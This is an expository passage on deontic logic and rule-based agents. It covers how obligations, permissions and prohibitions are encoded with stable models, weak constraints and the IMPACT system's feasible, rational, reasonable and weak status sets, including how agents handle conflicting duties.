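# Obligations and prohibitions in rule-based multi-agent systems: how they are specified and satisfied

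## What are obligations, rules and stable models?

A rule-based multi-agent system is a group of programs, or agents, that each decide what to do by reasoning from explicit if-then rules. Some of these rules state what an agent must, may or must not do. A general rule of this kind is called a norm, and norms can conflict. Suppose an agent has promised to meet a friend for lunch, but just beforehand a child in its care starts choking and needs to get to hospital. The agent can do either, but not both. *Deontic Logic* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses this case, called Plato's Dilemma, to illustrate a conflict that is easy to resolve, because the duty to the child overrides the duty to the friend.

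Other conflicts are harder because both duties come from the same norm, as when two people are drowning and a rescuer can reach only one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* points out that it makes no sense to say that a rule overrides itself.

The obvious way to program a duty is as a fixed limit, where the program rejects every course of action that breaches it, but this works only when duties don't conflict. If the lunch and hospital duties are both fixed limits, the program rejects every option, including the sensible one, and the agent is left with nothing to do. A designer cannot always prevent this by checking the norms beforehand, because norms that may look consistent on paper can conflict in particular circumstances. For example, a defence lawyer must keep a client's confidences and be candid with the court, and these duties are compatible until a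 client commits perjury.

Fixed limits also represent duties poorly. According to Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, norms differ from other constraints mainly in that people can typically violate them. For example, someone who ignores a parking fine still has the duty to pay it (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025, *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*). If an agent's program can represent a duty as both in force and broken, the agent can work out what to do next, such as apologising for the missed lunch.

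### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with duties. It took its modern form in the work of Georg Henrik von Wright in 1951, and its basic vocabulary is three operators, which attach to a statement p:

- O p: p is obligatory.
- F p: p is forbidden. This means the same as O ¬p, where ¬ stands for "not".
- P p: p is permitted. This means the same as ¬O ¬p.

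If p is "the car is in the bus lane", then F p is a duty to keep the car out of the bus lane. Permission here is only the absence of an obligation to the contrary, so P p means that there is no such duty.

The best-known system built on these operators is standard deontic logic. It adds three principles to ordinary propositional logic. Every logical truth is obligatory, which is mostly a technical convenience. If O(p → q) and O p both hold, then so does O q; this is axiom K. And then there is axiom D:

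O p → ¬O ¬p

If p is obligatory, then not-p is not obligatory. No axiom leads from O p to p, so the logic allows obligations that nobody fulfils.

The operators O and P can be explained in terms of possible worlds, the ways the world could be. A world is acceptable if every duty is met in it. O p is true when p holds in every acceptable world, and P p is true when p holds in at least one. Axiom D then amounts to assuming that there is always at least one acceptable world.

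That assumption is what the lunch case threatens. Going to the hospital makes lunch impossible. If we grant that whatever an obligatory act necessarily brings with it is obligatory too, the duty to go to the hospital yields a duty not to be at lunch. Now the agent has both O p and O ¬p, with p for "the agent is at lunch", and three lines are enough to wreck the system:

1. O p and O ¬p (the conflict).
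2. ¬O ¬p (from O p, by axiom D).
3. O q, for any q at all (O ¬p and ¬O ¬p contradict each other, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction).

Logicians call this deontic explosion. An agent with two clashing appointments acquires a duty to burn the restaurant down, and a duty not to.

Giving up axiom D is not enough to stop the explosion. "If not-p, then p implies q" is a logical truth, so O ¬p gives O(p → q), and axiom K together with O p then gives O q. In terms of possible worlds, no world contains both p and ¬p, so no world is acceptable, and every statement is trivially true in all acceptable worlds. Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012) reserve the name "conflict-tolerant" for logics in which the explosion does not happen. The simpler logics of this kind also lose inferences that nobody objects to. Suppose the agent also has a duty to visit Tom and a duty to hand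 Tom a letter if it visits, neither of which has anything to do with lunch. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the three main ways of weakening the logic all block the conclusion that the agent ought to hand over the letter.

Standard deontic logic also has trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations, which come into force because another obligation has been violated. In "Don't park here, but if you do, pay the fine", paying the fine is a contrary-to-duty obligation. Sensible-sounding sets of sentences that include such an obligation often turn out to be inconsistent in standard deontic logic, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains.

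### Rules and two kinds of negation

Computer scientists who want an agent to act on its duties, and not only to reason about them on paper, have often turned to logic programs. A logic program is a set of if-then rules from which another program, a solver, computes which statements hold. Here is one rule:

```
lunch :- promised, not emergency.
```

The symbol `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and", so the agent goes to lunch if it has promised to and there is no sign of an emergency. The part before `:-` is the head of the rule and the part after it is the body. A rule without a body, such as `promised.`, is a fact. A rule with variables is shorthand for all the rules that result from replacing the variables with particular names.

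Obligations fit easily into this format because rules can derive O(lunch) like any other statement. The IMPACT agent system, for example, uses rules about which actions are obligatory or forbidden. A program can contain both O(lunch) and O(hospital) as facts without explosion, because a solver derives only what some rule supports, and no rule derives an obligation to commit arson from those two facts.

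The word `not` in the rule above needs some care. It is default negation: `not p` holds when there is no derivation of p. Strong negation, written `-p`, is more demanding, and holds only when the program can derive that p is false. If a program contains nothing at all about p, then `not p` holds and `-p` does not. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had an example that shows why this matters. A school bus may cross the railway tracks if no train is coming. Compare two ways of writing that:

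```
cross :- not train.
cross :- -train.
```

Under the first rule, the bus crosses whenever the driver has no information about a train, including when the driver hasn't looked. Under the second, it crosses only once the driver has established that there is no train. Default negation suits "keep your promises unless something comes up", where demanding proof that nothing has come up would be absurd. Strong negation is usually safer when someone's life depends on the condition.

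### Stable models

It is easy to determine what follows from a program without default negation. We start with the facts and repeatedly add the head of every rule whose body holds, until nothing new appears. The result is the program's least model, the smallest set of statements that satisfies all the rules.

Default negation spoils this procedure. Whether `not q` holds depends on what the program derives in the end, and what it derives in the end may depend on `not q`. Gelfond and Lifschitz (1988), in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming*, got around the circle by guessing the answer first and then checking it:

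1. Guess a set M of statements.
2. Delete every rule whose body contains `not a` for some statement a in M. By the guess, a holds, so the rule can't apply.
3. In the remaining rules, delete every `not a`. By the guess, a doesn't hold, so the condition is met.
4. What is left has no default negation. Compute its least model. If that is exactly M, then M is a stable model.

The simplified program after step 3 is the reduct. A stable model, or answer set, is therefore a set of statements that contains everything the rules justify and nothing else. Gelfond and Lifschitz compare it to a set of beliefs that a rational agent might hold with the program as its premises. If the agent assumes those beliefs and simplifies the premises accordingly, it derives the same beliefs again.

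Three tiny programs show what can happen. The first has one stable model.

```
lunch :- not emergency.
```

The guess {lunch} is stable. It does not contain emergency, so step 3 removes the condition and leaves the fact `lunch.`, whose least model is {lunch}, the same as the guess. The empty set gives the same reduct, but it is not stable because the least model {lunch} differs from the guess. Any guess that contains emergency also fails, because step 2 deletes the only rule and the least model is then empty. If we add the fact `emergency.`, the only stable model becomes {emergency}, and lunch can no longer be derived. New information can therefore remove old conclusions, which never happens in classical logic.

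The second program is "p if not q; q if not p", here with lunch and hospital in place of p and q:

```
lunch :- not hospital.
hospital :- not lunch.
```

| Guess | Reduct | Least model | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| { } | `lunch.` `hospital.` | {lunch, hospital} | no |
| {lunch} | `lunch.` | {lunch} | yes |
| {hospital} | `hospital.` | {hospital} | yes |
| {lunch, hospital} | no rules | { } | no |

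The program has two stable models, and nothing in it favours either one. In 1988 this looked like a limitation, and Gelfond and Lifschitz counted such programs among those to which their semantics did not apply. Later researchers put multiple stable models to use in answer set programming (ASP), where a programmer describes a problem so that each stable model is one solution. Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner's 2009 introduction, *Answer Set Programming*, starts with a Sudoku, for which the programmer writes down what counts as a correctly filled grid and the solver finds one. For an agent, each stable model can be one possible course of action. Lunch is in one of the two models above and hospital is in the other, so either is possible but neither is inevitable.

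The third program has no stable model at all.

```
p :- not p.
```

If we guess the empty set, the reduct is the fact `p.`, whose least model is {p}. If we guess {p}, step 2 deletes the rule, which leaves the empty set. Each guess produces the other, so neither is stable. This is called an odd loop, because p depends on itself through an odd number of default negations, in this case one. In the lunch-and-hospital program, each statement depends on itself through two, which is an even loop, so a guess can reproduce itself. Eiter and colleagues note that adding `p :- not p.` to any program where p does not already occur removes all its stable models.

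Other versions of the reduct exist. *ASP-Core-2 Input Language Format* (Calimeri, Faber and colleagues, 2019), which describes the standard language of the ASP solver competitions since 2013, keeps only the rules whose entire body is true under the guess. This difference does not change the stable models of the programs in this section. *Thirteen Definitions of a Stable Model* (Lifschitz) reviews a series of such definitions, which agree with one another at least on programs of the traditional kind used here.

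### Integrity constraints and weak constraints

The destructive effect of an odd loop is useful if it strikes only when something has gone wrong. An integrity constraint is a condition that no accepted model may violate, and in ASP it takes the form of a rule with an empty head:

```
:- lunch, hospital.
```

This constraint rules out any model that contains both lunch and hospital. Gupta and colleagues explain such a constraint as shorthand for an odd loop, in this case `bad :- lunch, hospital, not bad.` If lunch and hospital both hold, the rule reduces to "bad if not bad" and the model is ruled out. If either is missing, the rule has no effect.

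Integrity constraints are the fixed limits from the beginning of this section, and it is now possible to see exactly how they fail. Take the program with two stable models and add both duties as constraints:

```
:- not lunch.
:- not hospital.
```

The first constraint removes the model {hospital} and the second removes {lunch}, so the program has no stable model. Gupta and colleagues propose writing obligations as constraints like these. In their approach, the programmer deals with conflicting norms by including some and leaving others out, so further conditions in the program have to settle the choice between lunch and hospital.

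A weak constraint is a condition that a model may violate at a cost. It starts with `:~` and ends with a weight, a level and, optionally, some further terms:

```
:~ not hospital. [1@2, hospital]
```

A model without hospital incurs a penalty of 1 at level 2. The solver adds up each stable model's penalties level by level and finds the model with the lowest penalties, comparing the highest level first and going down a level only to break a tie. Suppose the program also has `:~ not lunch. [1@1, lunch]`. The model {lunch} has a penalty of 1 at level 2 and none at level 1, while {hospital} has none at level 2 and 1 at level 1. So {hospital} is optimal, and it would be even if missing lunch had a weight of 1,000, because no penalty at level 1 can make up for a difference at level 2. If both constraints had the same level and weight, the two models would tie and both would be optimal. Hatschka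 and colleagues use these levels to rank obligations.

The word after the comma names the duty, so that the solver counts the two violations separately. Under Calimeri and colleagues' definition, a solver counts identical combinations of weight, level and terms only once. If both constraints ended in a bare `[1@1]`, an agent that stayed at home and neglected both duties would receive a penalty of 1 instead of 2, the same as an agent that neglected only one.

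## How are an agent's obligations and prohibitions written as rules?

A solver can derive the obligation O(lunch) from a program, but the agent will not fulfil it unless something connects the obligation to an action. In *Heterogeneous Active Agents*, Eiter, Subrahmanian and Pick made this connection for IMPACT, a software agent platform that the University of Maryland developed with universities in Israel, Austria and Germany. A journal version, *Heterogeneous Active Agents, I*, appeared in *Artificial Intelligence* in 1999.

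An IMPACT agent runs on top of ordinary software, such as a company's database or a route planner. The agent's state is the contents of that software's data structures at a given moment. The agent's rules query the state through function calls, for example to fetch every employee who earns more than 150,000 dollars. Each action has a precondition, which must hold in the state before the agent can carry the action out, and lists of what the action adds to the state and deletes from it. Integrity constraints limit which states are acceptable. For example, in a staff database, anyone earning more than 100,000 dollars might have to be at grade 6 or higher. Action constraints specify which actions the agent can't carry out together.

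The designer then writes an agent program, a finite set of rules about five statuses that an action can have:

- P(a): the agent may do a.
- F(a): the agent must not do a.
- O(a): the agent must do a.
- W(a): the agent has a waiver from the obligation to do a.
- Do(a): the agent does a.

The head of a rule is a single statement about a status. The body can contain other status statements and queries to the state, and either can be negated. Negation before a status works like default negation, so `not F(a)` means that F(a) cannot be derived.

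P, F and O come from deontic logic, but Eiter and colleagues did not adopt its possible-worlds account of their meaning. One reason is that actions in deontic logic typically have no effects, so the logic does not deal with actions that interfere with each other. For example, an agent may be permitted to move an object left on a grid and also to move it right. Either move alone is harmless, but if the agent makes both at once, doing all the deletions and then all the insertions, an object that started at (5,7) ends up at both (4,7) and (6,7). A stricter rule would accept a set of actions only if the agent could perform them one after another in some order, but checking this is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Classical deontic logic also lacks default negation and the Do operator, and most of its model theories lead to some paradox.

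### The tax-audit program

The main worked example is an agent that decides whose tax return to audit. It compares the income that each person declared with the total that employers reported paying them. In simplified notation, the program is:

```
O(audit(X))  :- declared(X,D), reported(X,R), D < 0.7*R.
P(audit(X))  :- declared(X,D), reported(X,R), D < 0.8*R.
F(audit(X))  :- declared(X,D), reported(X,R), D > 0.8*R.
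Do(audit(X)) :- P(audit(X)), reported(X,R), R > 200000.
O(notify(X)) :- Do(audit(X)).
```

An audit is obligatory if someone declared less than 70% of the reported income, permitted below 80% and forbidden above 80%. The agent audits everyone with a reported income above 200,000 whom it may audit, and it must notify anyone it audits. The database holds three people:

| Taxpayer | Declared | Reported by employers | Share declared | Audit |
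|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Smith | 50,000 | 81,000 | 62% | obligatory |
| Jane Shady | 78,000 | 100,000 | 78% | permitted |
| Denis Rumble | 35,000 | 34,000 | 103% | forbidden |

Smith earns 46,000 from one employer and 35,000 from another, for a total of 81,000. Shady earns too little for the rule about high incomes to apply, so the agent can choose whether to audit her.

### Feasible status sets

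A status set is any set of statements of these five kinds about particular actions. Most status sets make no sense. For example, a set might both permit and forbid the same audit. Eiter and colleagues narrow them down in stages, and the first stage uses two definitions.

A status set is deontically consistent if, for every action a:

- it does not contain both O(a) and W(a);
- it does not contain both P(a) and F(a);
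- if it contains P(a), the precondition of a holds in the current state.

It is closed if it contains everything that follows from these rules:

- O(a) implies P(a);
- O(a) implies Do(a);
- Do(a) implies P(a).

Regimentation is the assumption that the agent carries out every obligatory action. It lets us infer Do(a) from O(a), a step that was missing in the lunch case.

A status set S is then feasible if it meets four conditions:

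1. S contains the head of every rule whose body holds.
2. S is deontically consistent, and its Do actions respect the action constraints.
3. S is closed.
4. The state that results from carrying out all the Do actions in S satisfies the integrity constraints.

No feasible status set can contain both O(a) and F(a), because O(a) requires P(a) and P(a) excludes F(a). This is the counterpart of axiom D, but violating it has a different effect. In standard deontic logic, a contradiction makes everything obligatory. Here, a program consisting of the facts `P(a).` and `F(a).` has no feasible status set, so the agent has no status set to act on. A programmer can cause this by accident. If both 80% comparisons in the tax program included exactly 80%, a single taxpayer at exactly 80% would leave the agent with no feasible status set, and it could not even audit Smith.

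A program that derives both an obligation O(a) and a waiver W(a) also has no feasible status set, so a waiver does not cancel an obligation by itself. For the waiver to cancel it, the designer has to put `not W(a)` in the body of the rule that creates the obligation.

The clash between P and F has a practical use, too. To stop an agent from doing a and b together, the designer can invent a dummy action `nil` with no effects and add two rules:

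```
P(nil).
F(nil) :- Do(a), Do(b).
```

Any status set with both actions now permits and forbids `nil`, so it is inconsistent. Eiter and colleagues prove that a designer can replace every action constraint in this way without changing the outcome under the two refined semantics described below.

Regimentation also sets IMPACT apart from the constraints of Gupta and colleagues, which require p for an obligation and -p for a prohibition. A constraint can only eliminate models, so another rule must be able to produce p. In IMPACT, the obligation itself produces the action. This difference affects what follows when the tax agent must notify Smith if it audits him, and must audit him. Deontic detachment infers the duty to notify from the duty to audit, while factual detachment infers it only once the audit has happened. Gupta and colleagues' encoding keeps the two inferences separate, but in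 IMPACT they give the same result because O(audit) always produces Do(audit).

For the tax program, the smallest feasible status set has eight statements: O, Do and P for auditing Smith; O, Do and P for notifying Smith; P for auditing Shady; and F for auditing Rumble. Another feasible set adds Do(audit(shady)) and the three statements about notifying Shady that follow from it. Both sets comply with the rules and differ only in whether the agent uses its permission to audit Shady.

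The third part of deontic consistency looks dangerous, since a rule might permit or require something that is impossible at the moment. Eiter and colleagues therefore add a proviso to the first condition: a rule does not fire if its head, or a positive statement in its body, applies P, O or Do to an action whose precondition fails. A small driving program depends on this:

```
O(go_right).
O(drive(right)) :- Do(go_right).
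F(drive(L)) :- not free(L).
Do(drive(left)) :- F(drive(right)).
```

The precondition of `drive(L)` is that lane L is free. When something blocks the right lane, driving there becomes forbidden. The proviso prevents the rules from also deriving an obligation to drive there, and the last rule sends the car to the left lane. If both lanes are blocked, the car doesn't drive at all.

This behaviour is sensible, but it makes duties harder to track. Unlike the duty to pay a parking fine, which stays in force when ignored, the obligation to drive on the right disappears, and no later rule can refer to it.

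Leaving the proviso out is worse, because one rule that permits an impossible action is then enough to leave the agent without a feasible status set, as Eiter and colleagues pointed out. Deb, Jeong and colleagues (2024) later dropped the proviso in *Declarative Logic-based Pareto-Optimal Agent Decision Making*, which applies IMPACT to self-driving cars. The paper restates feasibility as eight conditions, without W and without negated statuses, but still requires permitted actions to be executable. Read literally, these conditions cause the same problem in the paper's own example, where a rule permits a car to accelerate from any speed, including speeds at which it isn't travelling.

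### Rational status sets

Because feasibility only excludes things, an agent with a feasible status set might audit Shady, or do something that no rule mentions, as long as nothing forbids it. Eiter and colleagues want the program to justify every action, so they require a status set to be grounded, which means that no smaller status set contained in it meets conditions 1 to 3. A status set that is both feasible and grounded is called rational.

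In the tax example, the set in which the agent audits Shady contains the eight-statement set, which already meets the conditions, so only the smaller set, without the audit, is rational. The agent uses its permission to audit someone only if a rule, such as the one about high incomes, requires the audit.

A program with no negation in front of a status is called positive, and it has at most one rational status set. The agent can compute it by starting from nothing and repeatedly applying the program and the closure rules. For the tax program, this goes as follows:

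1. The database alone yields O(audit(smith)), P(audit(smith)), P(audit(shady)) and F(audit(rumble)).
2. Since O implies Do, Do(audit(smith)) follows.
3. The rule about notification adds O(notify(smith)).
4. Closure adds Do(notify(smith)) and P(notify(smith)), and after that nothing new appears.

If the result is consistent and leads to an acceptable state, it is the rational status set; otherwise, no rational status set exists. Under reasonable assumptions, the whole computation takes polynomial time.

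Rational status sets work well when the designer has spelled out what the agent should do, but badly when the program consists mostly of permissions. In Deb and colleagues' example, the red car may travel at one to three cells per second, change lanes where a lane is available, and take either of two exits. Its only obligation is to refuse another car's request to move into the cell it is about to occupy. Until a request arrives, no rule produces a Do statement, so a rational status set would contain only permissions and no action, not even to continue at the current speed. Deb and colleagues instead use feasible status sets and choose among them by numerical objectives, such as making few lane changes.

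Programs with negation can have several rational status sets. In another version of the tax example, the agent must sue a man called Jim Black at the next time step, but it is forbidden to sue anyone whom it has neither interviewed nor sent a notice:

```
O(sue(black)).
F(sue(black)) :- not Do(notice(black)), not Do(interview(black)).
```

The agent can meet its obligation by sending a notice now, by interviewing Black now, or by doing both. All three options give feasible status sets, but only the first two are rational, because either step is enough on its own. Neither step appears in the head of any rule. The agent needs at least one of them because the lawsuit would otherwise be both obligatory and forbidden.

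Integrity constraints can't add extra actions in the same way, because groundedness leaves out condition 4. Eiter and colleagues explain this choice with an example. A rule requires the agent to record that John Smith earned 30,000 at a company. The database already lists him as earning 46,000 there, and an integrity constraint allows only one entry per person and company. Deleting the old entry and adding the new one is the smallest feasible way to follow the rule, but no rule requires the deletion. The smaller set, which only adds the new entry, meets conditions 1 to 3, so the set with the deletion is not grounded and the program has no rational status set. The agent therefore stops, which is preferable here to deleting records just to satisfy a constraint.

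One objection to rational status sets concerns what they leave open. Take these two rules:

```
F(a) :- P(a).
F(a) :- F(a).
```

The only rational status set here is empty, although one might expect F(a) to follow, since the rules make a forbidden whether it is permitted or forbidden to begin with. Eiter and colleagues read P(a) as "it is derivable that a should be permitted", and F(a) likewise, so neither has to be derivable. They think this suits the law, where an action's status may be undecided and settling it may even be impossible without contradiction. A designer who disagrees can insist on complete status sets, in which every action is either permitted or forbidden. In this example a complete status set must contain F(a), because P(a) would lead to a clash.

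### Reasonable status sets

There is a more serious problem with a very common kind of rule, "do a if a is not forbidden":

```
Do(a) :- not F(a).
```

There are two rational status sets, {Do(a), P(a)} and {F(a)}. The first matches the natural reading, in which the agent does a by default because nothing forbids it. The second qualifies because the rule's body, `not F(a)`, fails once a is forbidden, so the rule requires nothing. We cannot shrink this set to the empty set, because then `not F(a)` would hold and Do(a) would have to be in the set. So the agent may conclude that a is forbidden, although no rule has F(a) in its head.

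Eiter and colleagues trace this to contraposition. Under rational status sets, the rule is in effect also applied backwards, from "the agent does not do a" to "a is forbidden". To prevent this, they guess a status set and use it to form the program's reduct, as in stable model semantics. The reduct is always a positive program, and the guess is a reasonable status set if it is the reduct's rational status set.

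| Guess | Rational? | Reduct | Result of the reduct | Reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {Do(a), P(a)} | yes | `Do(a).` | {Do(a), P(a)} | yes |
| {F(a)} | yes | no rules | { } | no |

Only the set in which the agent does `a` remains. Negated queries to the state, such as `not free(L)`, stay in place because the current state already determines whether they hold.

A tax refund example shows how the rational and reasonable semantics differ. The agent must not send a refund to someone it has audited unless a human official has authorised the refund. If an official has authorised it and nothing forbids it, the agent sends it. John Doe has been audited, and an official has authorised his refund. The rational semantics still allows two outcomes, one of which forbids the refund even though no rule gives a reason to. Under the reasonable semantics, the agent sends Doe his refund. Doing only what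 all rational status sets have in common would not solve the problem, because the agent would then never act on a default rule of this kind.

Every reasonable status set is also rational, so the new definition only removes candidates, and sometimes it removes all of them. The program for the lawsuit against Jim Black has two rational status sets but no reasonable one. Suppose we guess that the agent sends a notice. The reduct then deletes the prohibition and leaves the obligation to sue, but we can't derive from that obligation that the agent sends a notice. The guess that it conducts an interview fails in the same way. If we guess that it does neither, the prohibition stays and conflicts with the obligation.

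So the same backward reasoning that wrongly withheld Doe's refund also let the agent work out that it should send Black a notice. Eiter and colleagues leave the choice to the designer and recommend rational status sets to anyone who wants contraposition. Under the reasonable semantics, the designer has to write down the missing step, for instance as a rule that an agent with a duty to sue someone tomorrow sends a notice today. That takes more work, but it makes every action traceable to a rule that produces it. For an agent that has to account for its actions, this seems the better choice.

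### The link to minimal and stable models

The three kinds of status set correspond to three ways of reading an ordinary logic program. A model of a program is a set of statements that satisfies all its rules. It is a minimal model if no smaller set contained in it is also a model. Eiter and colleagues illustrate the correspondence with this program:

```
a.
b :- a, not c.
```

It has three models:

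| Model | Minimal? | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | yes | yes |
| {a, c} | yes | no |
| {a, b, c} | no | no |

The model {a, c} is minimal because removing c would require adding b. It is not stable because no rule derives c, the same problem as with {F(a)} above.

To turn a logic program into an agent program, treat each statement as an action without precondition or effects, and put P in front of it everywhere:

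```
P(a).
P(b) :- P(a), not P(c).
```

Eiter and colleagues prove three theorems about this translation, which hold for any logic program:

- The models of the logic program correspond one to one to the feasible status sets of the agent program, if we look only at their P statements.
- The minimal models correspond one to one to the rational status sets.
- The stable models correspond one to one to the reasonable status sets.

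The restriction to P statements is needed for feasible sets because an agent may or may not do what it is permitted to do. Even if we ignore F, O and W, the three models in the example correspond to sixteen feasible status sets, which differ in which permitted actions the agent carries out. Groundedness removes these optional actions, so the other two theorems don't need the restriction.

These theorems translate logic programs into agent programs. They show that agent programs can express everything that logic programs can under each of the three readings, and that results about stable models, such as their links to other formal systems for default reasoning, carry over to agent programs. They do not show how to run an arbitrary agent program on an ASP solver. For feasible and rational status sets, a similar translation in the opposite direction is impossible in general, because a logic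 program of the kind used here always has a model and a minimal model, whereas an agent program may have no feasible status set, and deciding whether it has one is NP-hard even without integrity constraints. For reasonable status sets, Eiter and colleagues thought that a natural translation was possible but left it for later work. One obstacle is that an agent's state can consist of arbitrary data structures, which the usual definition of a stable model does not cover.

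### From status sets to action

The developers of IMPACT chose reasonable status sets for the working system. According to the survey *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents*, they wrote the implementation in Java, and a running agent repeatedly checks its messages, updates its reasonable status set and carries out the actions marked Do. Some programs have no reasonable status set, so Eiter and colleagues planned to implement regular agent programs, a restricted class in which every program has at least one.

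The basic system also assumes that the agent knows its state for certain. *Probabilistic Agent Programs* (Dix, Nanni and Subrahmanian, 1999) drops this assumption. Its example is a surveillance agent whose image software identifies a vehicle as one type of tank with 50% probability and as another with 40%. Rules can depend on such probabilities. In the simpler versions of the system, the agent still acts only if it is certain that an action's precondition holds. A further version lets it act when unsure, but takes considerably more computation.

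An agent can also have no valid status set because of a programming error, or because another program has changed its data. In *Error-Tolerant Agents*, Eiter, Mascardi and Subrahmanian have the designer supply a set of repair actions and a function that scores states, so that the agent can look for a good state from which it can continue. Meanwhile, it keeps answering requests that the fault doesn't affect. If one of thirty database tables is corrupted, for example, the agent can still answer queries that don't involve that table.

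Repairing the data does not help when the obligations themselves conflict. Suppose an agent must serve requests from two other agents but can serve only one at a time. Regimentation requires it to serve both, but an action constraint forbids this, so there is no feasible status set and the agent serves neither. Eiter and colleagues relax regimentation by introducing weak status sets, which allow the agent to leave an obligation unmet.

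## What should an agent do when it cannot meet every obligation?

The agent that can serve only one of two requests has a very short program. Call the requests r1 and r2:

```
O(serve(r1)).
O(serve(r2)).
```

This program has no feasible status set because an action constraint prevents the agent from serving both. The agent therefore does nothing and breaks two obligations, when it could have broken only one.

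Eiter and colleagues would expect the agent to serve at least one of the requests, and to choose freely if nobody has given it priorities or penalties. They argue that regimentation describes an ideal agent, whereas an obligation is only "a suggestion for what should be done". They therefore look for status sets in which the agent breaks obligations only as much as it has to.

### Enforcing only some obligations

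The problem comes from one closure rule, "O implies Do". Eiter and colleagues apply this rule only to actions in a chosen set A. The other two closure rules, "O implies P" and "Do implies P", still hold for every action.

Suppose a status set contains O(a), O(b) and Do(c). If A is {a, c}, the agent must do a and c but can leave b undone. If A is {b}, it must do b and c but can leave a undone. All three actions are permitted in both cases.

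A status set is A-feasible if it meets the four conditions for feasibility with this weaker closure. The definitions of A-rational and A-reasonable status sets change in the same way. If A contains every action, these are the ordinary definitions, and if A is empty, no obligation forces the agent to do anything. Eiter and colleagues therefore make A as large as possible. A status set is weak rational if it is A-rational for some A, and no strict superset A′ of A has an A′-rational status set. Weak reasonable status sets are defined in the same way, with "reasonable" in place of "rational".

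For the two requests, there are four choices of A to check, leaving aside actions that the program does not mention:

| Obligations enforced | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| serve(r1) and serve(r2) | serves both | violates the action constraint |
| serve(r1) | serves r1 | weak rational |
| serve(r2) | serves r2 | weak rational |
| none | serves neither | consistent, but A can grow |

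This gives two weak rational status sets. Both contain O(serve(r1)), O(serve(r2)), P(serve(r1)) and P(serve(r2)). One adds Do(serve(r1)) and the other adds Do(serve(r2)). These sets are also the weak reasonable status sets, because the program has no negation.

If the agent serves r1, its status set still contains the obligation to serve r2. This improves on the driving program, where the obligation to drive on the right vanished when something blocked the lane. Here the obligation remains in force even though the agent has broken it, so another rule can refer to it.

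Making A larger is the same as making the list of broken obligations shorter. This also means meeting as many obligations as possible if the obligations are fixed, but not necessarily if meeting one obligation creates another. The tax agent must audit Smith, and it must notify him if it audits him. Suppose we add an action constraint that it can't do both in the same step. The agent can audit Smith and break the duty to notify him, or skip the audit and break the duty to audit him. Neither list of broken obligations contains the other, so both options are weak rational, although the agent meets one obligation in the first case and none in the second. An agent can therefore avoid an obligation by neglecting the one that would have triggered it. That isn't obviously wrong, since an audit without notice may be worse than no audit, but a designer may not expect it.

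If a program has a rational status set, its weak rational status sets are exactly its rational ones, because A can then contain every action and no smaller choice is maximal. The same holds for reasonable status sets. A designer can therefore allow violations without changing how the agent behaves when it can meet all its obligations.

For programs without negation, each maximal choice of obligations to meet also determines everything else the agent does. The theorems of Eiter and colleagues support the claim that two weak rational status sets with the same maximal A are identical. However, they formally state the result for any two weak rational status sets that contain the same obligations, and their own example refutes that version because its two different status sets contain the same two obligations. With negation, even the corrected claim fails. For example, the agent that must sue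 Jim Black can meet its obligation either by sending him a notice or by interviewing him, and both are rational.

### Three requests

Now suppose there are three requests, and r1 takes up the agent's whole capacity, while r2 and r3 take up half each. The agent has an obligation to serve each of them, and action constraints exclude r1 together with r2 and r1 together with r3. Five combinations are possible:

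| Served | Obligations broken | Could the agent serve another as well? | Weak rational? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | r1, r2, r3 | yes, any of them | no |
| r1 | r2, r3 | no | yes |
| r2 | r1, r3 | yes, r3 | no |
| r3 | r1, r2 | yes, r2 | no |
| r2 and r3 | r1 | no | yes |

Both {r1} and {r2, r3} are inclusion-maximal, meaning the agent can't add another request to either. An agent that maximized cardinality, the number of obligations it meets, would always serve r2 and r3. ASP's weak constraints have this effect if every obligation gets the same weight at the same level. Under Eiter and colleagues' definition, the agent may instead serve r1, leaving two clients unserved rather than one, or a hundred if r1 excluded a hundred other requests.

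Counting obligations makes the choice depend on how the designer divides up the duties. Suppose someone rewrites the obligation to serve r1 as three obligations, to fetch an item, carry it and hand it over, each of which excludes serving r2 or r3. The count now favours r1 by three to two, although the agent's situation has not changed. The inclusion-maximal sets stay the same in substance, since the agent still either does everything for r1 or serves both r2 and r3.

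I̶nclusion also demands less, and whoever adds information later can build on it.

If every obligation has a positive weight, the set with the greatest total weight is always inclusion-maximal, because adding another obligation would raise the total. A designer can therefore start from the inclusion-maximal sets without excluding the best one, whatever the weights turn out to be.

Adding a cost function can also lead an agent to break more obligations. Eiter and colleagues let a designer use one to choose among weak status sets. If the cost depends only on which actions the agent carries out, it can never fall when the agent does more. Suppose each service has a cost of one. Serving r1 then has a cost of one, while serving r2 and r3 has a cost of two, so the agent serves r1 and breaks more obligations. To avoid this, the designer has to make the cost also depend on the resulting state, including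 how many clients are still waiting.

### What some maximal set requires, and what all of them require

Philosophers had the idea of looking for maximal consistent sets of duties well before IMPACT. In *Values and the Heart's Command* (1973), Bas van Fraassen argued against axiom D of standard deontic logic, which assumes that duties never conflict. He only sketched an alternative, which Horty developed in *Moral dilemmas and nonmonotonic logic* (1994). Horty used nonmonotonic logics, in which new information can remove old conclusions, as in stable model semantics.

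The account starts from a list of imperatives, such as "be at lunch" and "don't be at lunch". We then look for the maximal consistent sets, which are groups of imperatives that someone could fulfil together, but not if any other imperative from the list were added. On van Fraassen's approach, something ought to be the case if at least one of these sets implies it.

It may seem simpler to keep working with obligations and to restrict how they combine. Van Fraassen considered a rule of this kind, consistent aggregation, which derives O(p ∧ q) from O p and O q only if p and q are compatible. Van der Torre and Tan, writing in the journal *Logique et Analyse*, discuss a problem with it that they call van Fraassen's paradox. Let p be "the agent is at lunch" and q "the agent burns the restaurant down", and suppose that O p and O ¬p both hold:

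1. O(p ∨ q) follows from O p, if whatever a duty implies is also a duty.
2. ¬p is compatible with p ∨ q, so consistent aggregation gives O(¬p ∧ (p ∨ q)).
3. This implies O q.

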